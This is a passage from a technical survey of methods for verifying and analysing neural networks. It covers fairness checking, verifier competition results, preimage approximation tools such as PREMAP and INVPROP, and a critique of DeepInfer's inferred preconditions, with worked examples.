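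The tool, Libra, first runs a forward analysis that takes little compute and divides the input space into boxes along the non-sensitive inputs. If only one class is possible in a box, the box is fair. If several are possible, Libra counts the neurons whose on/off state is undetermined. If the count is low enough, Libra sends the box to the second stage; otherwise, it halves the box. Libra leaves undecided any box that reaches a minimum size without passing either test, although a later run with a larger budget can return to it.

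The second stage works backwards from each class to find the inputs in the box that lead to it, then drops the sensitive input from the description. If the same remaining values appear under two classes, the network treats some people differently only because of the sensitive input. Libra groups boxes with compatible on/off patterns, so one backward analysis can cover many boxes, and runs the groups in parallel.

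In a small constructed example, a network approves or denies credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Libra proves the network fair for amounts below 0.54 and finds age bias from 0.54 to 0.75. It excludes larger amounts because the box containing them has reached the minimum size. The verdict is therefore "fair" for 54% of the input space, "biased" for 21% and undecided for 25%.

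Urban and colleagues then tested whether Libra could find bias they had planted. They trained one group of networks on German credit data that they had made fair with respect to age. For a second group, they randomly gave bad credit scores to people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000. For requests above that amount, the median biased region covered 23.4% of the input space in the second group and under 7% in the first. They attribute the bias in the first group to training, since the data contained none. The percentages are somewhat too high because Libra measures a box drawn around each biased region, but the regions are exact.

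These networks had 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, and the method did not scale far beyond that. On census data with 23 inputs and a time limit of 13 hours, Libra analysed the entire input space of a network with 10 hidden neurons, but its best runs covered only 89% with 20 hidden neurons and 37% with 40. Coverage also depended heavily on the abstract domain, and with plain intervals in the forward stage it never exceeded 0.8% for the 40-neuron network. Narrower queries were easier, and for a network with 80 hidden neurons, Libra completed more than 99.9% of a query about a tiny part of the input space but at most 61% of a query about all of it.

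### What exact answers cost

Deciding whether a ReLU network has any failing input in a given box is NP-complete. Checking one pattern of on and off ReLUs is quick, because the network is linear under that pattern and linear programming will find a failing input if there is one. But there can be too many patterns to check them all. Any logical formula can also be translated into a ReLU network that has a failing input exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve all such formulas quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

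Input splitting is also limited, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten slices per input give 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance network, but 10²³ for the 23 inputs of the census networks. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually check only tiny neighbourhoods around chosen images, with the postcondition that the predicted class stays the same. Such a proof shows that small changes to a chosen image do not alter the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is right, and it covers no image outside the neighbourhood.

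The 2026 competition is the best available measure of what verifiers can do. The organisers ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

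| Problem set | Parameters | Network inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

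Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool handled the largest network, VGG-16, without difficulty, although some of that network's properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between two lines than a ReLU, and the benchmark's proposers had removed the problems that a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the proposers had also removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here needs independent confirmation.

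A single forward analysis is also becoming feasible for larger networks. Singh and colleagues precompute the parts of the computation that depend only on a network's architecture, and can run DeepPoly on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. The run produces bounds, but they may still be too loose to prove anything. The speed matters most for splitting, which repeats the analysis many times. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, splitting with their system proved 68 properties on which the same procedure timed out with an older implementation of DeepPoly.

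### When a proof does not match the running network

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round the results of their arithmetic. Several safe boxes in the example have an upper bound of exactly 0.5, the limit, so a tiny rounding error could push the computed output past it. Rounding can also affect the bounds that the verifier calculates. PyRAT's developers report that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU.

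Earlier competitions between verification tools accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be marked correct, because one had proved the original property and the other had refuted a slightly looser version. In 2026, the organisers, Ladner and colleagues, required the input to meet the specification exactly and recomputed the output with fixed software. If the output counted as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but could no longer overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the recomputed output is also rounded, so the verdict depends on the implementation for inputs very close to the boundary.

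Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth, but the organisers counted 94 of its answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, and its developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner had one such answer. Running the network easily exposes a wrong counterexample, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a failure. The organisers therefore want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that others can check.

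A cryptographic system by Zhong and colleagues lets a model's owner prove that the CROWN bounds hold without revealing the weights. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds. A hospital could use such a system to check a supplier's robustness claim about a classifier whose weights are secret, although the claim would still cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs.

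### Estimating how much of the input leads to failure

A map of regions also gives guaranteed limits on the failure rate if the probability of an input falling in each region is known. With uniformly distributed inputs, the sixteen boxes show that the example network's failure rate is between 12.5% and 37.5%. These limits are too wide to be useful if most inputs fall in undecided boxes.

Probabilistic abstract interpretation gives a single estimate instead. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2024) divide the possible values into cells and track the probability in each cell through the network's layers. In their worked example, two inputs take whole-number values from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and both neurons in the first layer apply a ReLU to the sum of the inputs. The method correctly gives a probability of 4/7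 that both neurons are zero and 3/7 that both are positive.

The results are generally estimates rather than proofs. The method records how much probability each cell holds but not how that probability is distributed within the cell, so it spreads the probability evenly when it has to return to individual values. Zhang and Wiklicky describe the outcome as "not safe but a more average case scenario", where "safe" means that the analysis never leaves out a possible behaviour.

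In a second paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) offer two alternatives to the grid and illustrate them on simple examples. One fits a smooth curve to the input probabilities and moves it through each layer. For the layer 2x + 1, they stretch the curve to twice its width without halving its height. If the curve stands for a probability density, the area under it doubles to 2, so it needs rescaling. The formula also uses the layer's inverse, which a ReLU lacks because it maps all negative values to zero.

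The other alternative groups the inputs into clusters, runs the network only on each cluster's centre, and counts all of the cluster's probability as failing if the centre fails. With the example's sixteen boxes as clusters, only the centres of the two corner boxes have outputs above 0.5, so the estimated failure rate is 12.5%, half the true rate. The centres of the four undecided boxes have outputs of exactly 0.5 and count as acceptable, although half the inputs in those boxes fail. With a hundred slices per side, the estimate rises to 24.5%, but the method itself gives no bound on the error for either grid.

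## Can the failing inputs be computed backwards from the output?

Forward analysis computes a set that contains every output from a given region of inputs, so someone has to choose the regions first. Backward analysis starts from the unacceptable outputs and computes which inputs lead to them. In practice, it returns a subset of these failing inputs, a superset of them, or both, rather than the exact set.

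The tools require the bad outputs to be described by linear inequalities that all hold at once. For the example network, the single inequality f > 0.5 is enough. The networks of VCAS, a benchmark for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending, give a score to each of nine advisories. A network advises "clear of conflict" when its output meets eight inequalities, each stating that one of the other advisories does not score higher. "Any advisory except clear of conflict" is harder to express because only one of the other eight has to score higher. A tool can run once for each of those eight and take the union of the results, or it can compute the inputs that lead to "clear of conflict" and examine the remaining inputs.

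### Conditions that force a program to fail

People looked for conditions that force a failure in ordinary programs before they did so in networks. In *Inferring Sufficient Conditions with Backward Polyhedral Under-Approximations*, Miné (2012) sketched a backward analysis for programs with numerical variables, mainly to find starting values from which no run can fail. In his example, a variable j starts between 0 and 10, a loop adds a random amount between 0 and 1 a hundred times, and the program then asserts that j is at most 105. A forward analysis finds final values up to 110, so the assertion can fail. The backward analysis finds that the program is safe if j starts at 5 or less, because the loop adds at most 100.

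With one change to the program, the same analysis can look for starting values from which every run fails. The analysis handles requirements that apply at every step, such as "never fails", but "eventually fails" concerns a single step that may lie far ahead. Miné therefore adds a counter, a technique borrowed from proofs that programs terminate. The counter goes down by one at each step, and at every step either it must still be above zero or the error must have occurred. No starting value guarantees failure in the loop above, because a run may add zero every time. But if each step added at least 0.5 and the assertion allowed j to be at most 55, every run starting above 5 would fail.

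Miné describes each set of states by one convex shape with flat sides, but going backwards often produces sets that are not convex. For example, if a program continues only when y ≤ 0, the states from which it cannot continue to a bad state include all those that were already good and every state with y > 0, which would fail the test. Miné keeps a convex part of such a set, which loses some valid starting values but never admits an invalid one. He called the construction "preliminary and essentially untried".

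Feed-forward networks avoid the trouble with loops, but every ReLU neuron acts as a branch.

### Too many pieces

An exact method by Matoba and Fleuret (2020) divides the input space into the regions on which the network is linear and solves the output inequalities on each region. The number of inputs limits how many of the neurons' on/off patterns can occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, so 20 neurons cut the plane into at most 211 pieces. With ten inputs, the same 20 neurons can produce 616,666 pieces, and with 20 inputs they can produce all 1,048,576 patterns. Each further layer can cut these pieces again.

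Zhang and colleagues ran the exact method on small networks. One, with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. The exact preimage for each lot consisted of 7 to 20 polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat sides, and took about 53 minutes to compute. For the VCAS networks, which have 21 hidden neurons, the preimages averaged 131 polytopes and took an average of 106 minutes. The method could not handle their next larger networks, which have 128 hidden neurons.

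### From a bad output to a polytope

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) avoids this enumeration by approximating the preimage instead of computing it exactly. Its algorithm mainly computes inner sets (under-approximations), while its successor, PREMAP, also computes outer sets (over-approximations).

The first step moves the output inequality into the network. A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a constant, so the tool can append it as one more linear layer. For the example network the new output is g(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) − 0.5, and an input fails when g is positive. (PREMAP also counts g = 0, which adds only the boundary.)

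The second step bounds g by linear functions of the input, using the linear relaxation already described. The bounds on f over the unit square were x1 − x2 from below and 1 from above, so

x1 − x2 − 0.5 ≤ g(x1, x2) ≤ 0.5

The third step is to treat each bound as a condition on the input. Every input where the lower bound is positive fails, and these inputs again form the lower right triangle. This inner set contains half of the failure set and no false alarms. An input can fail only where the upper bound is positive. Here the upper bound is 0.5 everywhere, so the outer set is the whole square.

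With several output inequalities, each adds a flat boundary, and the polytope is the part of the region that satisfies them all. In the parking task, the domain is a square with sides of length 2 and the first lot occupies the quarter nearest the origin, so the inequality that separates this lot from its neighbour should give a boundary at x1 = 1. Along the bottom edge of the domain, Zhang and colleagues' first bounds put the inner boundary at about 0.72 and the outer one at about 1.24.

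### Choosing the slopes

The lower bound in the example depends on the slopes of the lines below the two ReLUs. If these slopes are α₁ and α₂, the relaxation gives f ≥ s(x1 − x2), where s = α₁ − α₂. For s above 0.5, the inner set is a triangle with area

½ (1 − 1/(2s))²

This is 0.125 for s = 1 and 0.07 for s = 0.8. The set is empty for s between 0 and 0.5. Negative values of s give the same triangles at the upper left.

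An ordinary verifier would choose the slopes that give the highest guaranteed minimum of f on the square. That minimum is −|s|, so the best choice is s = 0, which gives the true minimum of 0 and an empty inner set. PREMAP instead adjusts the slopes to make the inner set as large as possible, or the outer set as small as possible. It estimates a set's volume from the share of random points that fall inside.

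A plain count gives no guidance while the set is empty, because a small change in the slopes leaves the count at zero. PREMAP therefore gives each point a smooth score that rises as the point gets closer to satisfying the inequalities, and improves the slopes by gradient steps on the total score. The smoothing also helps it choose where to cut a region. Compared with the plain volume count of the 2023 version, the smoothing reduced the number of polytopes for inner sets by 43.6% on average across the control tasks and the computing time by 51%.

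### Splitting a region

A single polytope rarely approximates the preimage well, so PREMAP splits the region in two and repeats the procedure on each part. At each step, it splits the region with the largest estimated difference in volume between the true preimage and the current polytope.

Like PyRAT, PREMAP can split on an input or on a neuron. For an input split, it tries halving the range of every input before choosing one. This works well for controllers with a few inputs, because a single split can fix the on/off state of many neurons. Images have too many inputs to try each one, so PREMAP splits on a neuron instead and picks the one that divides the sampled points most evenly. The boundary between a deeper neuron's on and off states is bent, so PREMAP uses a linear bound on the neuron's input as the dividing plane.

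In the example, the cut is along the line x1 = x2. Where x1 is larger, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so g is exactly x1 − x2 − 0.5. The two bounds coincide, so the inner and outer sets are both the lower right triangle. The other half of the square gives the upper left triangle, so both sets now equal the failure set.

This result requires the tool to update both neurons after the cut, because the cut also determines whether the second neuron is active. If the tool updates only the first, its upper bound on f where x1 > x2 is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which exceeds 0.5 throughout that half. The inner set would be exact, but the outer set would still be the whole square.

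Zhang and colleagues note that these effects on other neurons may matter more than the change to the split neuron itself. Recalculating the bounds with a standard solver would require solving two linear programs for every neuron after each cut. PREMAP instead adds the cut's constraint to the bounds, weighted by an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. In their experiments on images, this improved the inner sets, but the multipliers for the outer sets stayed close to zero and had almost no effect.

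A later version, PREMAP2, handles the example better. It is described in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025). PREMAP2 checks whether all the sampled points in a region lie on the same side of a neuron and, if they do, splits on that neuron before running the slow optimisation. In the half where x1 is larger, the second neuron is off for every sample, so PREMAP2 would split on it immediately. An inner set can leave out a part of the region that no sample reached with little loss. An outer set has to keep any such part unless a bound proves it empty, because otherwise a failure could lie outside the set.

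PREMAP returns a union of polytopes that do not overlap, so one can add their volumes and test an input against their inequalities without running the network. The tool can stop at any time because the result is valid after every cut. Apart from the effects of randomness in the optimisation, further cuts never shrink the inner set.

### What the two sets promise

If the tool starts from the bad outputs, its verdict is "fails" for inputs inside the inner set, "safe" for inputs outside the outer set, and "undecided" for inputs in between.

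Most published experiments start from an acceptable output or from one of the network's possible actions. When the output is acceptable, the inputs computed from it are safe and those ruled out fail.

Researchers report the quality of either set as a coverage ratio, the volume of the set divided by the volume of the true preimage. A ratio of 0.9 for an inner set means it contains 90% of the preimage, and a ratio of 1.1 for an outer set means it is 10% too large. In the example, the cut changed the inner set's ratio from 0.5 to 1 and the outer set's ratio from 4 to 1.

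A good ratio for the acceptable inputs can reveal little about the failures. Suppose 1% of a domain fails and the tool's inner set covers 90% of the acceptable inputs. The remaining 10.9% of the domain contains every failure, but only about one in eleven of those inputs fails. The outer set can be even less informative. The entire domain is only 1.01 times as large as the acceptable part, so using it as the outer set meets a target of 1.1 without identifying any failing input. Björklund and colleagues found many such trivial outer sets in their image experiments, because most changes to an image do not affect the predicted class. Starting from the bad outputs is a better way to find failures, even if it takes one run for each wrong class.

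Inner sets of acceptable inputs can still bound the failure rate. In one VCAS scenario, one's own aircraft is climbing and the other aircraft is below it and descending, so "clear of conflict" is the right advice. In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found polytopes that cover 90.8% of the scenario's inputs and in which the network always gives this advice. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure rate is therefore at most 9.2%.

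The 90.8% figure is less certain than the statement about each polytope. The 2023 algorithm used sampling to decide when to stop, then calculated the exact volume to check whether it had reached the required share. PREMAP's published procedure relies on the sampled estimate. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals. With 2,000 samples per region, their 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

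Volume also treats all inputs as equally likely, so PREMAP2 lets users give some inputs more weight. Björklund and colleagues used this on a small network that predicts high income from five variables, weighting each combination of values by how common it is. The network predicted high income for between 51.1% and 53.2% of women and between 66.9% and 68.5% of men. These limits come from the inner and outer sets but also depend on sampling. The weights were so uneven that the samples carried only 4% to 7% as much information as the same number of equally weighted ones, and the estimates varied from run to run.

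### Coverage and time on controllers

Both PREMAP papers use the same five control tasks: parking, VCAS, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and steering an aircraft back into formation behind another (Dubins Rejoin). The table gives the coverage of the inner set and the time taken. Runs stopped at a coverage target of 0.9 for parking and VCAS and 0.75 for the other three tasks. Runs with neuron splits also had a ten-minute limit.

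| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | PREMAP, input splits | PREMAP, neuron splits | PREMAP2, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 0.945 in 1 s | 0.915 in 1 s | 1.000 in 0.2 s |
| VCAS | 4 | 21 | 0.908 in 11 s | 0.905 in 4 s | 0.964 in 0.8 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 0.755 in 31 s | 0.266 in 600 s | 0.776 in 21 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 128 | 0.751 in 76 s | 0.488 in 600 s | 0.750 in 30 s |
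| Dubins Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 0.751 in 183 s | 0.000 in 600 s | 0.465 in 596 s |

Zhang and colleagues produced the column for input splits, and Björklund and colleagues produced the other two on a processor without a graphics card, so small differences in time mean little. With neuron splits, the older tool's coverage falls from over 90% on the smallest networks to zero on the largest, while PREMAP2 reaches the target on four tasks and gets a little over halfway on the fifth. Input splits reach the target on every task but take increasingly long. For controllers with few inputs, the choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons can matter more than the version of the tool.

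Larger input regions also take more time and more polytopes. For Dubins Rejoin, tripling the range of one input raised PREMAP's time from 183 to 590 seconds and the number of polytopes from 211 to 677. The 2023 version had stopped at 57.6% on the larger region, after 21 minutes and 1,002 polytopes. A monitor can use a failure condition made up of hundreds of polytopes in eight dimensions, but an engineer would learn little from reading it.

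Outer sets usually took less computation than inner ones. On the larger Dubins Rejoin region, PREMAP took 42 seconds and 43 polytopes to bring the outer set within 25% of the true volume. This is partly because the sides of each subregion already help to enclose the preimage, whereas an inner polytope must stay within stricter limits.

### Using the output to tighten the bounds

INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, uses the output inequality earlier in the calculation. Only inputs that could lead to the chosen output matter, so INVPROP narrows the range of each hidden neuron to values compatible with that output. In the half of the example's square where x1 is larger, a failing input must satisfy x1 − x2 > 0.5, so x1 must be above 0.5 and x2 below 0.5. The analysis can discard the rest of that half before it computes any further bounds.

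INVPROP was designed to compute outer sets. To obtain an inner set, one can reverse each output inequality, compute an outer set for each reversed inequality, and remove these outer sets from the domain. The remaining region is guaranteed to lie inside the preimage, but it is not a simple list of separate polytopes.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed PREMAP, compared it with INVPROP. On the parking task, INVPROP's outer sets were slightly tighter than PREMAP's, with an average ratio of 1.059 against 1.081, and took less time. On the larger controllers, PREMAP was faster throughout. For Dubins Rejoin, INVPROP's inner set covered 44% after six minutes, while PREMAP's covered 76.5% after 13 seconds. For Cartpole, INVPROP took 225 seconds to find an outer set with a ratio of 1.119, while PREMAP met its target and stopped after 6 seconds with a looser set, at 1.242. Zhang and colleagues attribute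 INVPROP's running time to its repeated tightening of every layer's bounds, work that grows with the square of the number of layers. They suggest combining INVPROP's bounds with PREMAP's rules for choosing cuts.

Kotha and colleagues also applied INVPROP to a network trained with an extra output for inputs unlike its training data. They computed an outer set that contains every input the network classifies as ordinary, so any input outside it triggers the extra output. Björklund and colleagues added an inner set, which contains only inputs the network classifies as ordinary. PREMAP2 computed both sets in under ten seconds for this network, which has two inputs and two layers of 200 hidden neurons. The sets show only how the network classifies inputs, and it can still misclassify them.

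### Images

For images, these tools, like verifiers, are limited to the neighbourhood of one picture. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used a network with six layers of 100 neurons that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount and computed an inner set of the changed pictures that the network still classifies correctly. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the inner set covered 75% of the preimage for changes of up to 0.08, and computing it took about five minutes. For the same network, coverage fell to 16.5% at 0.09. The region grows very quickly with the size of the allowed change. In 784 dimensions, raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by about 10⁵².

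PREMAP's adjustable weights later raised coverage at 0.09 to 75.1%, in six minutes. They helped much less when the pixels in a small patch of the image could take any value. For a four-by-four-pixel patch at the centre, coverage rose only from 38.2% to 42.7%. A seven-by-seven patch in the corner was easier, with 86.1% covered in six seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence the output more and so leave more neurons undecided.

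An inner set can give information that a verifier does not. For digit images with changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes of correctly classified images that, in sampling, appeared to cover the whole region. This does not prove that no image fails, because the samples could have missed a small failing part. For a Cartpole property that does not hold for every input, the verifier returned only "no", while PREMAP described 94.9% of the inputs that meet it.

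Björklund and colleagues tested two network designs for classifying traffic signs, placing patches of three by three to six by six pixels on images of 32 by 32 pixels. One network had three fully connected layers of 300 neurons. The other was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had fewer parameters but many more neurons, with 28,800 in its first layer alone. The table shows the average coverage of the inner sets and the share of runs that reached 90% coverage within ten minutes.

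| Tool | Fully connected: coverage | Runs finished | Convolutional: coverage | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 54% | 50% | 37% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 88% | 85% | 71% | 70% |

Both tools covered less on the convolutional network. The difficulty depends on how many neurons can be either on or off within the region. PREMAP2's largest gains came from better rules for choosing which neuron to split. The most useful rules estimate how much relaxation error a split would remove, while PREMAP's rule measures only how evenly the split divides the samples.

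These results also cover a much smaller problem than the image size suggests, because only the patch can vary. With three colour values per pixel, the tools handled between 27 and 108 changing inputs. Each result applies to only one patch position.

### Networks built for easier bounds

Another approach is to change the network. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) analyses networks that use Bernstein polynomials in place of ReLUs. A Bernstein polynomial is defined by a list of coefficients, and on its interval its value stays between the smallest and the largest of them. For example, z − z² on the interval from 0 to 1 has the coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0, so it must lie between 0 and 0.5, although its true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the interval in half makes the bound exact, because the largest coefficient on each half is 0.25.

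BernBRS computes the inner and outer sets in the same run. It bounds the outputs for a region of inputs by linear functions and accepts the region if the bounds prove that every input reaches the target outputs. If they prove that no input does, it discards the region. Otherwise it works backwards from the target to narrow the ranges of the neurons and inputs, much as INVPROP does, and computes the bounds again. If the region is still undecided, BernBRS splits it on the input or the neurons that should reduce the gap between the bounds most.

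BernBRS can split on several neurons together without producing every combination. Dividing each neuron's range into low, middle and high parts would give 3ᵖ regions for p neurons, or 59,049 for ten. BernBRS divides only the middle part again when it moves to the next neuron, which gives at most 2p + 1 regions, or 21 for ten. The low and high parts remain coarse until the tool returns to them.

Albool and Shoukry apply the method to two models that imitate larger systems. One is a simplified, linearised version of a simulated running robot and its controller. The other is a Bernstein network trained to reproduce part of TinyBERT, a small language model used here as a text classifier. The guarantees hold for the imitations, which the researchers compare with the original systems only by experiment. So even if BernBRS proves that the Bernstein network misclassifies every input in a region,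 TinyBERT may still classify some of them correctly.

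## Can conditions be inferred from weights and activations without proof?

The tools that compute preimages guarantee the direction of their errors, but this takes a lot of computation when many neurons can be either on or off. Two other methods infer conditions more directly from a trained network. DeepInfer, by Ahmed and colleagues, uses the weights to calculate one bound for each input feature, but proves nothing about the result. Prophecy, introduced by Gopinath and colleagues in 2019, looks for patterns in the activations (the values neurons take when the network runs) that accompany a given outcome. A solver can then try to prove that some of these patterns guarantee the outcome.

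### Pulling a requirement back through the layers

DeepInfer starts from a postcondition on the output and works back to the input one layer at a time. For two layers N₀ and N₁ that run in that order, with postcondition δ, Ahmed and colleagues write

wp(N₀ · N₁, δ) = wp(N₀, wp(N₁, δ))

where wp stands for the weakest precondition. The precondition of the later layer becomes the postcondition of the earlier one. This rule is exact, so any error has to come from the rules for single layers.

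DeepInfer's worked example has eight inputs, two linear hidden layers of twelve and eight neurons, and one output neuron. The output neuron applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the postcondition is a "prediction interval" of at least 0.95. DeepInfer's rules treat this number as a plain bound on the output, although in statistics a prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability.

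The sigmoid is easy to undo because it always increases. The output is at least 0.95 exactly when z is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The weighted sum is harder. It has the form z = Wx + b, where x holds the eight values from the previous layer, W the weights and b the bias, the constant that the neuron adds. Infinitely many choices of x give z = 2.94. DeepInfer selects one with a least-squares inverse of the weights and turns it into bounds:

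γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

x ≥ γ · 2.94 − b

Each of the eight values now has its own lower bound. Using these bounds as the postcondition for the second layer gives twelve bounds, and repeating the step for the first layer gives one bound for each of the eight input features.

In this example, the exact answer is simpler than DeepInfer's. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so z is a weighted sum of the eight features plus a constant, and the weakest precondition is one inequality on that sum. This inequality lets a high value in one feature make up for a low value in another, which eight separate bounds cannot do.

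The postcondition is also a poor measure of correctness. If an output near 1 means "diabetes" and an output near 0 means "no diabetes", requiring an output of at least 0.95 rejects every correct "no diabetes" prediction. Even the postcondition's exact preimage would only describe the inputs that produce confident positive predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

### The same calculation on one linear layer

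A single layer with two inputs is enough to test whether the result is actually a weakest precondition. Suppose the layer computes y = x1 − x2, inputs can be negative, and y must be at most 0.5. The weakest precondition is then x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5, which includes every input on one side of a slanted line.

The weights are (1, −1) and their pseudo-inverse is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the limit of 0.5 gives (0.25, −0.25), so the bounds are

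x1 ≤ 0.25 and x2 ≤ −0.25

Breaking the bounds is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. The input (1, 0.9) breaks both bounds but gives an acceptable output of 0.1, while the input (0, −1) meets both bounds but gives a failing output of 1.

The pseudo-inverse correctly finds (0.25, −0.25), the input closest to the origin among those whose output is exactly 0.5. The mistake is to treat that point's coordinates as limits for all inputs. The limit on x2 is also in the wrong direction, because a larger x2 lowers the output. If the limit were x2 ≥ −0.25 instead, x1 − x2 could not exceed 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so every input within the bounds would satisfy the requirement. Reversing the bound wherever a weight is negative gives a sufficient precondition for any layer with one output. This precondition is still not the weakest, because it rejects (1, 0.9), which also satisfies the requirement.

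With two layers, the bounds can become unrelated to the requirement. In the example network, the pseudo-inverse of the last layer turns the limit of 0.5 on the output into a limit of 0.25 on each hidden neuron. These two limits cancel in the first layer, leaving x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0. Every input in the unit square except the origin breaks at least one of these bounds, although three quarters of the square meets the requirement.

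### Problems in the printed rules

These calculations use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix. The formula printed in the paper requires WᵀW to be invertible, which is impossible when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. In the worked example, the formula therefore fails for the second layer, which has twelve inputs and eight outputs, and the third, which has eight inputs and one output. Standard numerical libraries compute the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, so DeepInfer's software may well avoid the problem.

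The printed rules also subtract the bias too late. To solve y = 2x + 1 for x, one subtracts 1 and then divides by 2, so y ≤ 5 means x ≤ 2. The printed rules divide first, which gives a bound of 5/2 − 1 = 1.5. For the second layer of the worked example, the printed order is impossible, because it would subtract a list of eight biases from a list of twelve numbers.

The rule for ReLU neurons adds a second bound from the point where the neuron switches off. For relu(x) ≤ 0.5, the printed rule requires both x ≤ 0.5 and x ≤ 0, so it rejects x = 0.3 even though relu(0.3) = 0.3 is within the limit. For a lower limit above zero, such as relu(x) ≥ 0.5, the extra bound excludes no valid inputs.

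Correcting the inverse and the order of subtraction would not make the bounds exact. The bounds are wrong even in the one-layer example, which has no bias and uses an inverse that exists.

### From bounds to a verdict

DeepInfer allows some bound violations before it rejects an input. It first counts how often each feature breaks its bound in a validation set, which is data kept aside during training. The average of these counts over all features is the threshold. For new data, DeepInfer counts the violations of each feature again and compares each count with the threshold. The verdict is "correct" if fewer than half of the features are above the threshold, "incorrect" if more than half are, and "uncertain" if exactly half are.

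The printed algorithm does not work properly on a single new input. Suppose the validation set has 100 patients and each feature falls outside its bounds 40 times on average. For one new patient, each feature has a count of 0 or 1. Both are below 40, so the algorithm gives every patient the verdict "correct". The published results include "incorrect" verdicts, so the software presumably scales the counts, a step the printed algorithm omits.

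If the counts were divided by the number of inputs, which is the obvious choice, the threshold would be 0.4, with broken bounds above it and intact ones below. Any other threshold between 0 and 1 would separate them equally well. The verdict on a single input would be a majority vote among the features, all weighted equally regardless of how much they affect the output, and the validation set would have no influence on it.

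In the one-layer example, this vote labels the acceptable input (1, 0.9) "incorrect" and the failing input (0, −1) "correct". For the example network, it labels every input inside the unit square "incorrect". This catches all failures, but three out of four inputs it flags are acceptable.

Broken bounds could still correlate with wrong predictions on real data, since an unusually high or low feature value may break a bound and also make an error more likely. The derivation does not establish this correlation, so it has to be tested. Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests on 29 networks trained on four tables of numerical data, with 8 to 28 features.

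An earlier approach, conformance constraints, derives its conditions from the training data alone, so two models trained on the same table get the same conditions. DeepInfer's bounds differ between models, and checking them doesn't require running the network. The DeepInfer paper gives the average overhead as 0.22 seconds, but its other figures indicate that this number is a ratio, meaning 22% of the training time. On the diabetes data, for example, DeepInfer ran for 0.66 seconds on average and training took 8.88 seconds, and the paper reports an overhead of 0.07.

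The rules cover only fully connected layers. For images and text, Ahmed and colleagues suggest extracting features first and inferring bounds on those. These bounds would restrict the features, not the pixels or words, so turning them into a condition on the original input would take another step.

*Design by contract for deep learning APIs and models* (Ahmed, 2024) uses the assumptions inferred from a trained model to identify its important features, so that developers can remove the others. This is less demanding than predicting failures, because a ranking of features can help even if the bounds behind it do not separate failures from successes.

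### Learning rules from neurons

Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records the neuron activations at one layer, usually near the output. It labels each input according to whether the output meets the postcondition, then trains a decision tree to predict the label from the activations. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests, so each path through it is a list of conditions that must all hold. Prophecy keeps a path as a rule only if it is pure, meaning all the training inputs that follow it have the same label. The number of these inputs is the rule's support.

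Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two classes. In its first layer, one neuron receives x1 − x2 and the other receives x1 + x2. The postcondition is that the network predicts class 1.

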